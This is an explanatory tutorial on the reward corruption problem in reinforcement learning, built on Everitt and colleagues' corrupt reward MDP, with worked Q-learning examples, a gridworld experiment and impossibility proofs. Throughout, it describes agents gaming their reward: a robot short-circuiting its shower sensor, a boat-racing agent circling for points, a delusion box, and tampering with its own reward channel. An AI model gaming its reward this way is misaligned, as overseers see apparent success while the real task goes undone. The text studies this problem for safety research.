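# Reinforcement learning when states misreport their own reward

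## States, rewards and reports

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward, and over many repetitions shifts toward behaviour that brings larger rewards. Engineers train game players, robots and language models this way. The method depends on the rewards being correct. A faulty sensor, a bug or a carelessly written scoring rule can make the reward wrong in some situations but not others, and an agent that looks for high rewards may then come to prefer the situations where it is wrong.

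Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, named this the reward corruption problem and formalised it. The task is to learn behaviour that is good by the true reward even though the reward data may be false. In one of their examples, a hypothetical household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it give the maximum reading. The example is small enough to work through in full.

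### The robot's decision problem

Suppose the house has three rooms in a row: a kitchen, a hall and a shower. The *state* is the room the robot is in. In each state the robot chooses an *action*: stay, move one room toward the kitchen, or move one room toward the shower. A *transition function*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. If the wheels slip on the doorstep one time in ten, a move from the hall toward the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.1. From here on, we assume the wheels do not slip, to keep the arithmetic short. A *reward function*, R(s), gives the worth of one time step in each room: 0.8 in the kitchen, where there are dishes to wash, 0.2 in the hall, where there is a little dust, and 0 in the shower, where the robot only gets wet.

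Together these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This constrains how the designer describes the state more than it constrains the world. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a can-collecting robot whose state is its battery charge, because searching on a low battery may leave it stranded. If the house robot's past similarly affected what happened next, the designer would have to include the relevant part of that past in the state.

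A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "go to the kitchen and stay there". The agent looks for the policy with the highest cumulative reward, which can mean accepting a poor step now for better ones later. When the task has no natural end, the usual practice is to multiply each later reward by a further power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

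The discount factor γ keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives early rewards more weight than late ones, as if the interaction had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.9, staying in the kitchen forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. A robot that starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there has a discounted return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, and no other policy does better from the hall.

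An agent that knew T and R could compute this answer without moving. In reinforcement learning, the agent knows neither, so it has to find out by entering the rooms and reading its rewards.

### True reward and observed reward

The textbook Markov decision process (MDP) has only one reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and they warn designers that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". For example, a chess program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. But the MDP itself has no symbol for the difference between the reward someone wanted and the reward the agent gets.

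Everitt and colleagues supply one by splitting the reward in two. The *true reward*, R(s), is what being in state s is worth by the designer's intention. The *observed reward*, R̂(s), is the number the agent receives in state s. A *corruption function*, C, turns one into the other:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In a room where the sensor works, the function leaves the true reward unchanged, so C(kitchen, r) = r for every r. In the shower, it always returns the maximum, so C(shower, r) = 1 for every r.

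| State | True reward | Corruption function | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | r becomes r | 0.8 |
| Hall | 0.2 | r becomes r | 0.2 |
| Shower | 0 | r becomes 1 | 1 |

A *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP, is an MDP with an added corruption function. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, a transition function, a true reward function and a corruption function. A *misreporting state* ("corrupt state" in the literature) is a state whose observed reward differs from its true reward. An *overstating state* is one whose observed reward exceeds its true reward.

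Every CRMDP therefore contains two ordinary MDPs with the same states and transitions but different rewards, and the agent interacts only with the observed one. Moving from the hall to the shower and staying there is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 in observed reward, which beats the kitchen's 7.4, but only 0.2 in true reward. So a learning algorithm can work correctly, find the best policy for the rewards it receives, and still send the robot to the shower.

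Some wrong readings do no harm. If the sensor added 0.1 in every room, every policy in this endless task would gain the same 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and their order would not change. (In a task that the agent can end, even a uniform error may matter, because it rewards or penalises lingering.) Harm comes from errors that differ between states. A reading that is too low reduces the robot's true reward only if the room was among the best available, but one that is too high can lead it to choose any room, however bad.

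Experiments in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) support this asymmetry in a rather different setting, language models that learn from rewards they generate themselves. When the total amount of injected reward error was the same, errors that mostly rewarded wrong answers did much more damage than errors that mostly withheld reward from right ones. Removing all of the errors that withheld reward helped less than removing some of those that rewarded wrong answers. Errors that depended on the model's current behaviour also did considerably more damage than errors that didn't.

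### Self-observation

The agent can learn only from its history: a state, an observed reward, an action, the next state, the next observed reward, and so on. This history never includes the true rewards. Each observed reward concerns only the state the agent occupies at that moment, so Everitt and colleagues describe the states of ordinary reinforcement learning as *self-observing*.

Every reading the robot gets about the shower comes from a sensor in the shower, the one place where the sensor fails. A thousand hours in the kitchen give the robot correct readings of the kitchen but no information about the shower, and each new check in the shower repeats the fault. Everitt and colleagues call an overstating state of this kind "self-aggrandising", since no observation from anywhere else can contradict its high figure.

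In the usual reinforcement learning set-up, the agent learns about a state's reward only from that state (self-observation), but a designer can change this. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot what showering is worth. Information about a state other than the agent's current one is called *decoupled feedback*. Without it, or some assumption to take its place, the agent cannot tell from the readings which of them are wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved this as an impossibility theorem.

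### Why more data does not help

Researchers have long studied rewards with errors in them, and many methods cope well. A broken sensor needs its own theory because it makes a different kind of error. Suppose the kitchen reading is only noisy, and its errors around the true value of 0.8 are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The mean of 100 readings then has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the mean of 10,000 readings has one of 0.003, so the robot can estimate the true value accurately by taking enough readings.

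The shower reading is 1 on every visit, so the mean is still 1 after 10,000 visits, and a robot that treats repetition as evidence becomes very confident in a false value. The shower reading is a biased estimate of the true reward, whereas the kitchen reading is unbiased. Adding random noise to the short-circuited reading would not change the bias, because averaging would remove the noise and leave the 1.

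The same holds for algorithms that never compute a mean for each state. REINFORCE runs the current policy many times and uses the rewards to estimate which way to adjust it. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that when every reward includes a bias b(s, a), averaging over more runs reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias, except where changing the policy would not affect the total reward bias collected. The estimate is valid for a different MDP, with the same dynamics but the biased reward, so more runs only bring it closer to the correct direction for that MDP.

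The same distinction applies to human judgments. When a network learns to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers, random rating mistakes do fairly little harm, because neural networks often tolerate a lot of random mislabelling with only a moderate loss in performance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts these mistakes with bias caused by the raters' condition, which skews ratings in one direction and mostly affects certain kinds of question. Raters who work under the same conditions may share this bias, in which case hiring more of them will not cancel it.

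*RLNVR* (2025) notes that theories of noisy reward mostly assume either that the noise is zero on average or that an adversary chooses it within known bounds, and that real feedback often fits neither description. Everitt and colleagues considered an assumption of the second kind, that true and observed reward never differ by more than some small ε, but rejected it because all of their own examples violate it. In the shower example, the two rewards differ by the full width of the scale.

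### Regret

To say how badly a misled agent does, one needs a measure, and the usual choice is *regret*: how much less reward the agent collects than the best policy that knows the environment. In a CRMDP it is essential to count this in true reward. Writing G(π, t) for the true reward that policy π can expect to collect from the start up to time t, Everitt and colleagues define

regret of π at time t = max over π′ of [G(π′, t) − G(π, t)]

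with no discounting. Let the robot start in the hall and take 100 further steps. The best policy earns 0.2 + 100 × 0.8 = 80.2. A robot that goes to the shower and stays there earns 0.2, so its regret is 80. In observed reward the same robot has collected 100.2 and appears to have beaten the best policy by 20. An engineer who watched only the reward curve would see a success.

Any learner accumulates some regret while it explores. If it then finds the best policy, its total regret stops growing, and regret divided by time falls toward zero. The robot in the shower keeps losing 0.8 at every step, so its time-averaged regret stays at about 0.8. True rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible average regret is 1.

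The agent does not know which CRMDP it is in. A second house could have the same readings but a working shower sensor. Its designers really do want the robot in the shower, scrubbing tiles, and the true reward there is 1. In that house the shower policy has no regret, and the kitchen policy has a regret of 0.2 a step. The *worst-case regret* of a policy is its highest regret in any of the possible environments. Over these two houses, it is 0.8 a step for the shower policy and 0.2 for the kitchen policy. The kitchen policy looks safer only because so few houses were considered, and adding one where the kitchen sensor is the broken one can change the comparison.

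### Where the model came from

The CRMDP grew out of work on *wireheading*, an older and looser name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them. An agent that maximises reward will program the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. They calculated that it will do this at the latest once it assigns a probability above 1 / (2 − r̄) to the box existing, where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. For an agent that expects 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

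The direct forerunner is *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). In its model, each state has an "inner reward", which is the state's true worth, and a "self-delusion function", which converts the inner reward into the one the agent sees. The function may be the identity, or it may return 1 for everything, as in the kitchen and the shower. But the model covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also makes the assumption, which Everitt and Hutter called "very natural", that rewards stay correct unless the agent deliberately interferes with them.

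The corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), introduced in 2017, does not require an agent to intend to corrupt its reward. A robot whose reward is corrupted in the shower may have gone in to clean it. Everitt and colleagues credited Amodei and colleagues (2016) with observing that corrupt rewards are likely to trouble much more limited systems than the highly capable agents of the wireheading literature, and they wanted one model to cover the whole range. Besides the shower, their examples include a boat-racing agent that circled for points and lost every race, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and an agent that infers what a person wants from the person's actions but systematically misreads them in one particular state. The first three cases fit the model directly, since each has a set of states where the observed reward differs from the true one, and the corruption function specifies by how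 much. The last is harder to fit to the model because the agent observes a human action instead of a reward.

The model is general because it does not specify what causes a false reward, so it treats a bug and deliberate tampering the same way. Some of what it leaves out may matter, and Everitt and colleagues listed several gaps as open questions. The agent always knows correctly which state it is in, so the model excludes a robot whose location sensor also fails in the shower. The corruption function stays fixed over time, which fits a short circuit better than an agent that keeps reprogramming a delusion box. The number of states is finite, so the agent can in principle visit them all. Later researchers have mostly kept the definition and varied the assumptions around it. For example, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes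 that false rewards stand out sharply enough for an algorithm to find them.

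## How a learner settles in a state that overstates its reward

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward each choice will bring in the long run, then make the choice with the highest estimate. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest, so a reader can trace a false reading through its arithmetic, from the robot's first visit to the shower until it stays there for good.

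### The Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted total the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R̂(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target is the sum of the first two terms in the bracket, which are the reading the agent just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, s′. The whole bracket is the *prediction error*, the target minus the old entry. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. The true reward R(s) does not appear in the formula.

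Suppose the robot's house has only two rooms. The kitchen is now worth 0.9 a step, and its sensor works. The shower is worth 0, but its sensor reads 1. In each room, the robot can stay or move to the other. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every entry start at 0.

The robot starts in the kitchen and stays there. Its first target is 0.9, so the entry for staying rises from 0 to 0.45. The second target is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 1.305, and the entry rises to 0.8775. Each further stay shrinks the prediction error by 5%, and the entry approaches 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

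Then a random move takes the robot into the shower. If it stays, the same update applies with an observed reward of 1 instead of 0.9. The entry for staying in the shower rises to 0.5, then 0.975, passes 9 on the 45th stay, and approaches 10.

A robot that leaves the shower at once returns to it in stages. By the readings, one step in the shower followed by a return to the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. A round trip from the kitchen is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 9.09, slightly more than the 9 for staying in the kitchen. The robot starts moving back and forth between the two, and each trip gives it another chance to try staying in the shower. If it keeps trying every action, the table converges to the values in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the values the same algorithm would learn from the true rewards.

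| Room and action | Learned from the readings | Learned from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, stay | 9.81 | 9 |
| Kitchen, move | 9.9 | 8.19 |
| Shower, stay | 10 | 7.29 |
| Shower, move | 9.91 | 8.1 |

The value of staying in the kitchen is now 9.81 instead of 9 because the estimate is based on the robot leaving for the shower one step later. In both rooms, the false reading reverses the ranking of the two actions.

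The robot's observed return is 10 if it stays in the shower forever and 9 if it stays in the kitchen forever, a difference of 0.1 per step. But staying in the shower loses it 0.9 of true reward per step. The true loss can be large even when the observed advantage is tiny. If the shower's observed reward were 0.91, its advantage would be only 0.01 per step, and the robot would still lose 0.9 per step by staying there.

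### The prediction error falls to zero

Once the entry for staying in the shower has reached 10, another stay gives a prediction error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. A robot that had never left the kitchen would have the same error there, since 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0. Q-learning changes its table only in response to prediction errors, so it leaves both the false value and the correct one unchanged. If the formula used the true reward, the error in the shower would be −1, and the robot would soon leave.

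*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its model, each round of readings is false with probability ε, and the false readings can take any value. Under the usual conditions on the learning rate, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the correct values for a different MDP, whose reward function is the average reading. This is because the learner is in effect running on that other MDP, where the standard convergence theorem applies. The argument holds however often the readings are false, so it also covers a shower that misreports on every visit.

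Rare false readings can reverse a learner's choice if they are large enough. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. If 1% of each action's readings are false, at −299 for the first action and +299 for the second, the average readings become −2 and +2. False readings can't be this large in a CRMDP, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The shower's sensor would have to fail on more than 90% of steps for its average reading to exceed the kitchen's 0.9. A state that always misreports meets this condition.

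The repair that Maity and Mitra propose also fails here. Their algorithm keeps the past readings for each state and action, pulls extreme ones back to a threshold and averages the result. This works when most readings for each pair are uncorrupted. In the shower every reading is 1, so none stands out. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this line of work to learners that may also receive false information about the next state. It too assumes that each observation is corrupted only with some probability.

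### Overstating states attract visits, understating states repel them

A learner uses its estimates to choose which states to visit, and it can check only the estimates for states it visits. This can bias the estimates even when rewards are noisy but accurate on average. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that under two natural conditions, a procedure that favours the options with the best results so far will on average underestimate every option.

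The smallest example has two options, each giving a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once, then retries the one that gave the higher reward, or the first option if they tie. It estimates an option's value by averaging the rewards it has received from that option. If the first option starts with a 1, the learner always retries it, and the expected estimate falls from 1 to 0.75. If it starts with a 0, the learner retries it only half the time, and the expected estimate is 0.125. Over both cases, the expected estimate is 0.4375, below the true value of 0.5. The estimate is too low on average because the learner is less likely to retry the option, and so correct its estimate, after an unlucky start.

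This result concerns an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing the option, or when to stop, because results are good pushes the bias of the sample mean upward. So the option a learner settles on may look better than it is even when all its rewards are reported correctly, though in that case this overestimate shrinks as visits accumulate.

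When a state overstates its reward, the learner's overestimate does not shrink with more visits. The learner keeps returning, as it would to an option that had given high rewards by luck, but every visit confirms the high figure. It ends up with more data about this state than about any other, and all of that data is wrong. Because the robot checks the shower constantly, it would correct its estimate at once if the readings changed. Suppose someone repaired the sensor while the robot was in the shower. The next reading would be 0, the entry for staying would drop from 10 to 9.5, and the robot would leave for the kitchen on the following step.

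A learner avoids a state that understates its reward. If a pantry is worth 1 but its sensor reads 0, the robot stops going there after a few visits and stays in the kitchen instead. It then loses 0.1 of reward a step, compared with 0.9 in the shower. Repairing the sensor would not change the robot's behavior until a random move took it back to the pantry.

Researchers who study human decisions call this kind of avoidance the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which, as *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells it, sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Simulated reinforcement learners show the effect too. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, learners that weighted recent experience heavily, or nearly always chose the option with the highest estimated reward,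 tended to abandon a risky option after a few bad results and get stuck with a safe one.

The evidence from people is more mixed. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first phase that made one bag look better. A preference for that bag persisted when the task was to avoid losses, but no lasting preference appeared when the task was to win money.

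### Why taking the maximum finds rare errors

Suppose a house has 1,000 rooms, and 999 of them have accurate reward sensors and true rewards of up to 0.95. The last room has a true reward of 0, but its sensor reads 1. A robot that picks a room at random would choose the last one once in a thousand times on average, but a robot that picks the room with the highest reading would choose it every time, even though all the other readings are accurate.

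The damage depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences among the best rooms with working sensors, as well as how rare they are. If the broken sensor gave a random reading between 0 and 1, the reading would probably fall below that of the best room with a working sensor, and the error would do no harm. A short circuit that drives the sensor to the top of its scale is close to the worst case.

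*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a measure differs from the real goal by a random error, the effect of selecting harder on it depends on how the errors are distributed. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.) Selecting harder means keeping a smaller top share of the candidates, and Q-learning keeps only the top action in each state. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting harder weakens the measure's link to the goal only very slowly. If they follow a power law, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Selecting fewer than the top 14% can then be counterproductive, even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

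*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two mechanisms, both at work here. In the "optimizer's curse", the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, because errors helped it rank first. A learner can correct for this by discounting high estimates according to how noisy they are. In "extremal Goodhart", optimisation leads from the range where measure and goal agree into one where they behave quite differently. The shower is closer to extremal Goodhart, so a correction based on the noise in ordinary rooms would not help.

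Q-learning is also known to overestimate values for a different reason. Its update takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which on average exceeds the maximum of the true values. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reduces this bias by using several estimates of each value instead of one. In the shower, those estimates would all converge to 10 because they learn from the same reading.

### The gridworld experiment

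Everitt and colleagues tested ordinary learners in a simulated gridworld of 25 tiles. One tile reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each and reported it correctly. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent knew its coordinates and could move in four directions or stay put. The discount factor was 0.9, and the environment never reset.

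They ran two versions of Q-learning, which differ in how they explore. The first, called ε-greedy, takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The second, softmax, always chooses at random but gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. Each version ran 100 times for a million steps, with these average rewards per step:

| Good tiles | Learner | Observed reward | True reward |
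|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.923 | 0.0085 |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 |
| 2 | Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.921 | 0.031 |
| 2 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.074 |
| 4 | Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.924 | 0.0092 |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |

Only the false tile misreported its reward, by exactly 1, so the difference between the two columns is the share of steps on which the agent collected the false reading. With one good tile, this share is about 91% for ε-greedy Q-learning and 64% for softmax. The remaining 9% for Q-learning is close to what its random moves alone would produce. Its true reward is consistent with this, since spending 8.5% of the time on empty tiles worth 0.1 gives 0.0085. An agent that moved entirely at random would have earned a true reward of roughly 0.1 a step, more than either learner did.

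Adding good tiles hardly helped Q-learning. It still chooses one tile where staying seems to be worth 10 over four where staying is worth 9, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many good alternatives there are. The slightly higher figure with two good tiles would make sense if one of them was next to the false tile, so that some random moves from the false tile landed on the good one.

### Why random exploration does not help

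Random moves are the usual fix for a learner that settles too early, and they work when the learner has missed something that a visit would reveal. The Q-learning agent in the gridworld had a million steps to explore, and its visits to the good tiles correctly showed a reward of 0.9. More exploration would only confirm that this is lower than the overstated reward of 1.

Randomness sometimes pushes the agent off the false tile, which explains why softmax earned a little more true reward. But it pushes the agent off good tiles just as readily, and where the agent lands depends on the layout of the environment. Everitt and colleagues give an example of an unfavourable layout with two states, an honest one with a reward just under 1 and a false one that reports a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. From either state, one action leads to the honest state and all the others lead to the false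 one.

With 100 actions, an ε-greedy learner that explores 10% of the time picks the one action that doesn't lead to the false state once in a thousand steps. Even a learner acting completely at random would pick it only once in a hundred. Softmax does no better, since it gives each of the other 99 actions a higher probability. At any setting of the randomness, the learner spends at least 99% of its time in the false state. Quantilising agents, which choose at random among high-reading states rather than among actions, earned more true reward in the same gridworld.

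### When capture fails

A learner has to find the overstating state before it can settle there. If the robot starts in the kitchen with every entry at 0 and never moves at random, then the first time it stays, the entry for staying rises above the entry for moving, and it never sees the shower. This protects the robot only by accident, since it would also miss a better room. The theorem that Q-learning converges to the best policy for its readings assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which means it does find the shower.

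Distance can also protect a learner that discounts the future. Put two empty tiles worth 0.1 each between the kitchen and the shower. The trip is now worth 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 7.29 ≈ 8.36 by the readings, less than the 9 for staying in the kitchen. But a single random step out of the kitchen is enough to send the robot to the shower, because from the first empty tile, going on is worth 8.29 and going back only 8.2. Getting back from the shower would take three random steps in the right direction. The protection also weakens as the discount factor rises. At 0.99, the robot would leave the kitchen on purpose even with eleven empty tiles in between.

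In some environments the agent cannot stay in the state with the false reading. Everitt and colleagues assume in some of their theorems that every state has an action for staying put, but note that this rarely holds outside toy problems. Suppose the shower pushes the robot out after every step. If the robot had to pass through a hall worth 0.2 before returning, its readings would average 0.6, less than the 0.9 it would get by staying in the kitchen. If the shower opened directly onto the kitchen, the robot could alternate between the two. Its readings would then average 0.95, more than it would get by staying in the kitchen, while its true reward would fall to 0.45. A learner can therefore settle into a loop that includes a falsely high reading, even if it cannot stay in that state, provided that the other readings in the loop are high enough.

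All of these cases assume that the learner finds the best policy for its readings. Learners built on neural networks may not, and Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that this can make the problem worse. Metoyer used PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy directly, in a gridworld where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was also rewarded for relieving three simulated needs, which it could reset at any time with one extra action. This is sensor tampering, since the action changes the information that the reward function receives, but it is a useful comparison.

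The extra reward could total at most 0.75 in an episode. On every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task gave more reward than that, so even the policy with the highest observed reward solved the task, pressing the reset once or twice on the way. Yet the agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Unlike the shower robot, which fails because it optimises its readings correctly, these agents would have solved the task if they had optimised theirs correctly. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents solved the task in every run.

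## Why the reward signal alone cannot expose a false report

Averaging more readings does not correct a false report, and neither does exploring more rooms. Everitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably spot the broken sensor from patterns in the readings without some assumption about which false readings are possible. They called this a No Free Lunch theorem, after Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorems of that name about optimisation.

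### Two houses with the same readings

In the two-room house, the kitchen is worth 0.9 a step and its sensor works, while the shower is worth 0 and its sensor reads 1. Subtracting each true reward from 1 gives a mirror house, where the kitchen is worth 0.1 and the shower is worth 1. The mirror house's sensors produce the same readings as the original's, so its kitchen sensor reads 0.9 when the true reward is 0.1, and its shower sensor correctly reads 1.

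| Room | Reading in both houses | True reward, original house | True reward, mirror house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot chooses its actions from what it has observed, and the two houses give it identical observations, so it behaves the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if it acts at random. Suppose it spends k of its t steps in the kitchen on average. The count leaves out the starting room, since no policy can change the reward there. In the original house the robot earns a true reward of 0.9k. In the mirror house it earns 0.1k + (t − k), which is t − 0.9k. The two totals add up to t for every k, so a policy that increases the true reward in one house reduces it by the same amount in the other.

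The best policy is to stay in the kitchen in the original house, which earns 0.9t, and to stay in the shower in the mirror house, which earns t. The robot's regret is therefore 0.9(t − k) in the original house and 0.9k in the mirror house. The two regrets add up to 0.9t, so at least one is 0.45t or more.

| Policy | Regret per step, original house | Regret per step, mirror house | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
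| Always in the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always in the shower | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half the time in each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No policy has a lower worst case than the one that splits its time evenly, and that policy ignores the readings altogether.

### The general proof

Theorem 11 in the paper extends this to any number of states. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof takes six steps, in which G(μ, π) denotes the expected true reward of policy π over t time steps in environment μ.

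1. Take any environment μ, with true reward R and corruption function C. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states and transitions, the true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and the corruption function C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). Since every such function is possible, μ⁻ is a possible environment too.
2. The readings agree, because C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)). Any policy π therefore acts the same way in both environments.
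3. The two true rewards of each state add up to 1, so G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can reach in μ, and m the lowest. By step 3, the policy with the lowest total in μ has the highest in μ⁻, and that total is t − m.
5. The regret of π is M − G(μ, π) in μ. In μ⁻ it is (t − m) − (t − G(μ, π)), which is G(μ, π) − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
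6. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in μ. Choosing the μ for which this gap is largest gives the theorem.

The proof puts no restriction on π, so the policy may remember everything, act at random, use unlimited computation and know the layout of the house in advance. The result also holds for every t, so training for longer does not help.

For large houses, the difficulty is greater than a factor of two. Suppose a robot can go straight from any of 100 rooms to any other, and every sensor gives the same reading regardless of the true reward. The robot must spend at most a hundredth of its time in at least one room. In one of the possible houses, that room is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, so the robot's regret is at least 0.99 per step.

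Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot that distrusts the reward it gets in the shower and bakes cakes instead. The reward for cakes might be the false one, and the designers might want the robot in the shower. They did not find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption function is possible, the observed rewards have no connection with the true ones. The theorem is useful because it shows that a designer has to assume some connection between them.

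### Assumptions meant to make the problem easy

Everitt and colleagues then restricted the possible environments in two ways. The first is *limited reward corruption*. Some states are *safe*, meaning that the designers have made sure their readings are correct, as they might for the laboratory where they built the robot. The other states are *risky*, and at most q of them misreport, but the robot doesn't know which. If no state is safe and q equals the number of states, the assumption rules nothing out, and if q is 0, it rules out all false readings.

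The second restriction, the *easy environment* assumption, has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- In every state, it has an action for staying there.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The last part of the assumption guarantees that good states are common. Everitt and colleagues note that at least half of the risky states are worth 1/2 or more, and at least a third are worth 2/3 or more. With 100 risky states, the worst is worth at least 0.01 and the best is worth 1. This excludes hopeless cases, such as a house where the only good room has an observed reward of 0, like all the others. The guarantee doesn't extend to safe states, because if they were sure to have high rewards, the robot could simply stay in one.

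These restrictions block the mirror argument. Mirroring a house turns every working sensor into a faulty one, unless the room is worth exactly 0.5. A house with two faults among 100 rooms therefore has a mirror image with nearly 100 faults, far above any small limit q.

The restrictions also make it easy for a robot with no reward sensor to limit its regret. If it can move freely and picks one of 100 risky rooms at random at every step, it earns at least 0.505 per step on average, so its regret is at most 0.495. An agent that uses its readings intelligently should do better.

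### An agent that treats reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter proposed one candidate for such an agent in their earlier paper. It would use its reward signal to infer what is truly valuable, instead of maximising the signal itself. Such an agent gains nothing from a reading it believes to be false.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea with two idealised agents. Both start with a belief b, which assigns a positive probability to every possible environment. The *reward-maximising agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward, and the *evidence-weighing agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward:

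reward-maximising: max over π of Σ b(μ) Ĝ(μ, π)

evidence-weighing: max over π of Σ b(μ) G(μ, π)

Here Ĝ is the total observed reward, G is the total true reward, and the sums run over all possible environments μ. Given enough time, both agents first explore and then exploit what they have learned. If the evidence-weighing agent concludes that a room with a high observed reward probably has a low true reward, it avoids that room.

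For any number n of risky states and any limit q of at least 2, Theorem 16 gives a class of environments that satisfies all the assumptions above and in which the average regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n in the worst case. With 100 risky states, it approaches 0.99.

The construction works in a house with five risky rooms. From any room, the robot can go directly to any other or stay where it is. True rewards can be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, any safe rooms are worth only 0.2, and at most two sensors are faulty. The robot visits every room and finds readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It has now seen everything there is to see, so it settles in whichever room its beliefs favour. For each choice, there is a possible house with these same readings in which the choice is as bad as it can be:

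| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True rewards if the robot settles in room 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True rewards if it settles in room 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| True rewards if it settles in room 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

A trusting robot settles in room 5. In its bad case, the sensors in rooms 1 and 5 are faulty and the rooms' true rewards are swapped, so the robot earns 0.2 a step when it could earn 1 in room 1. A suspicious robot might take a perfect reading as a sign of a short circuit and settle in room 4. In its bad case, room 5's sensor works and room 4's is faulty. A very suspicious robot might choose room 1, and its bad case is a house where every sensor works. In all three cases, the regret is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 a step.

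The construction needs a second false reading to satisfy the assumption that good rooms are common. If only room 5's reading were false, and the room were really worth 0.2, two of the five rooms would be worth 0.2 and none would be worth 1. Raising room 1's true value to 1 satisfies the assumption.

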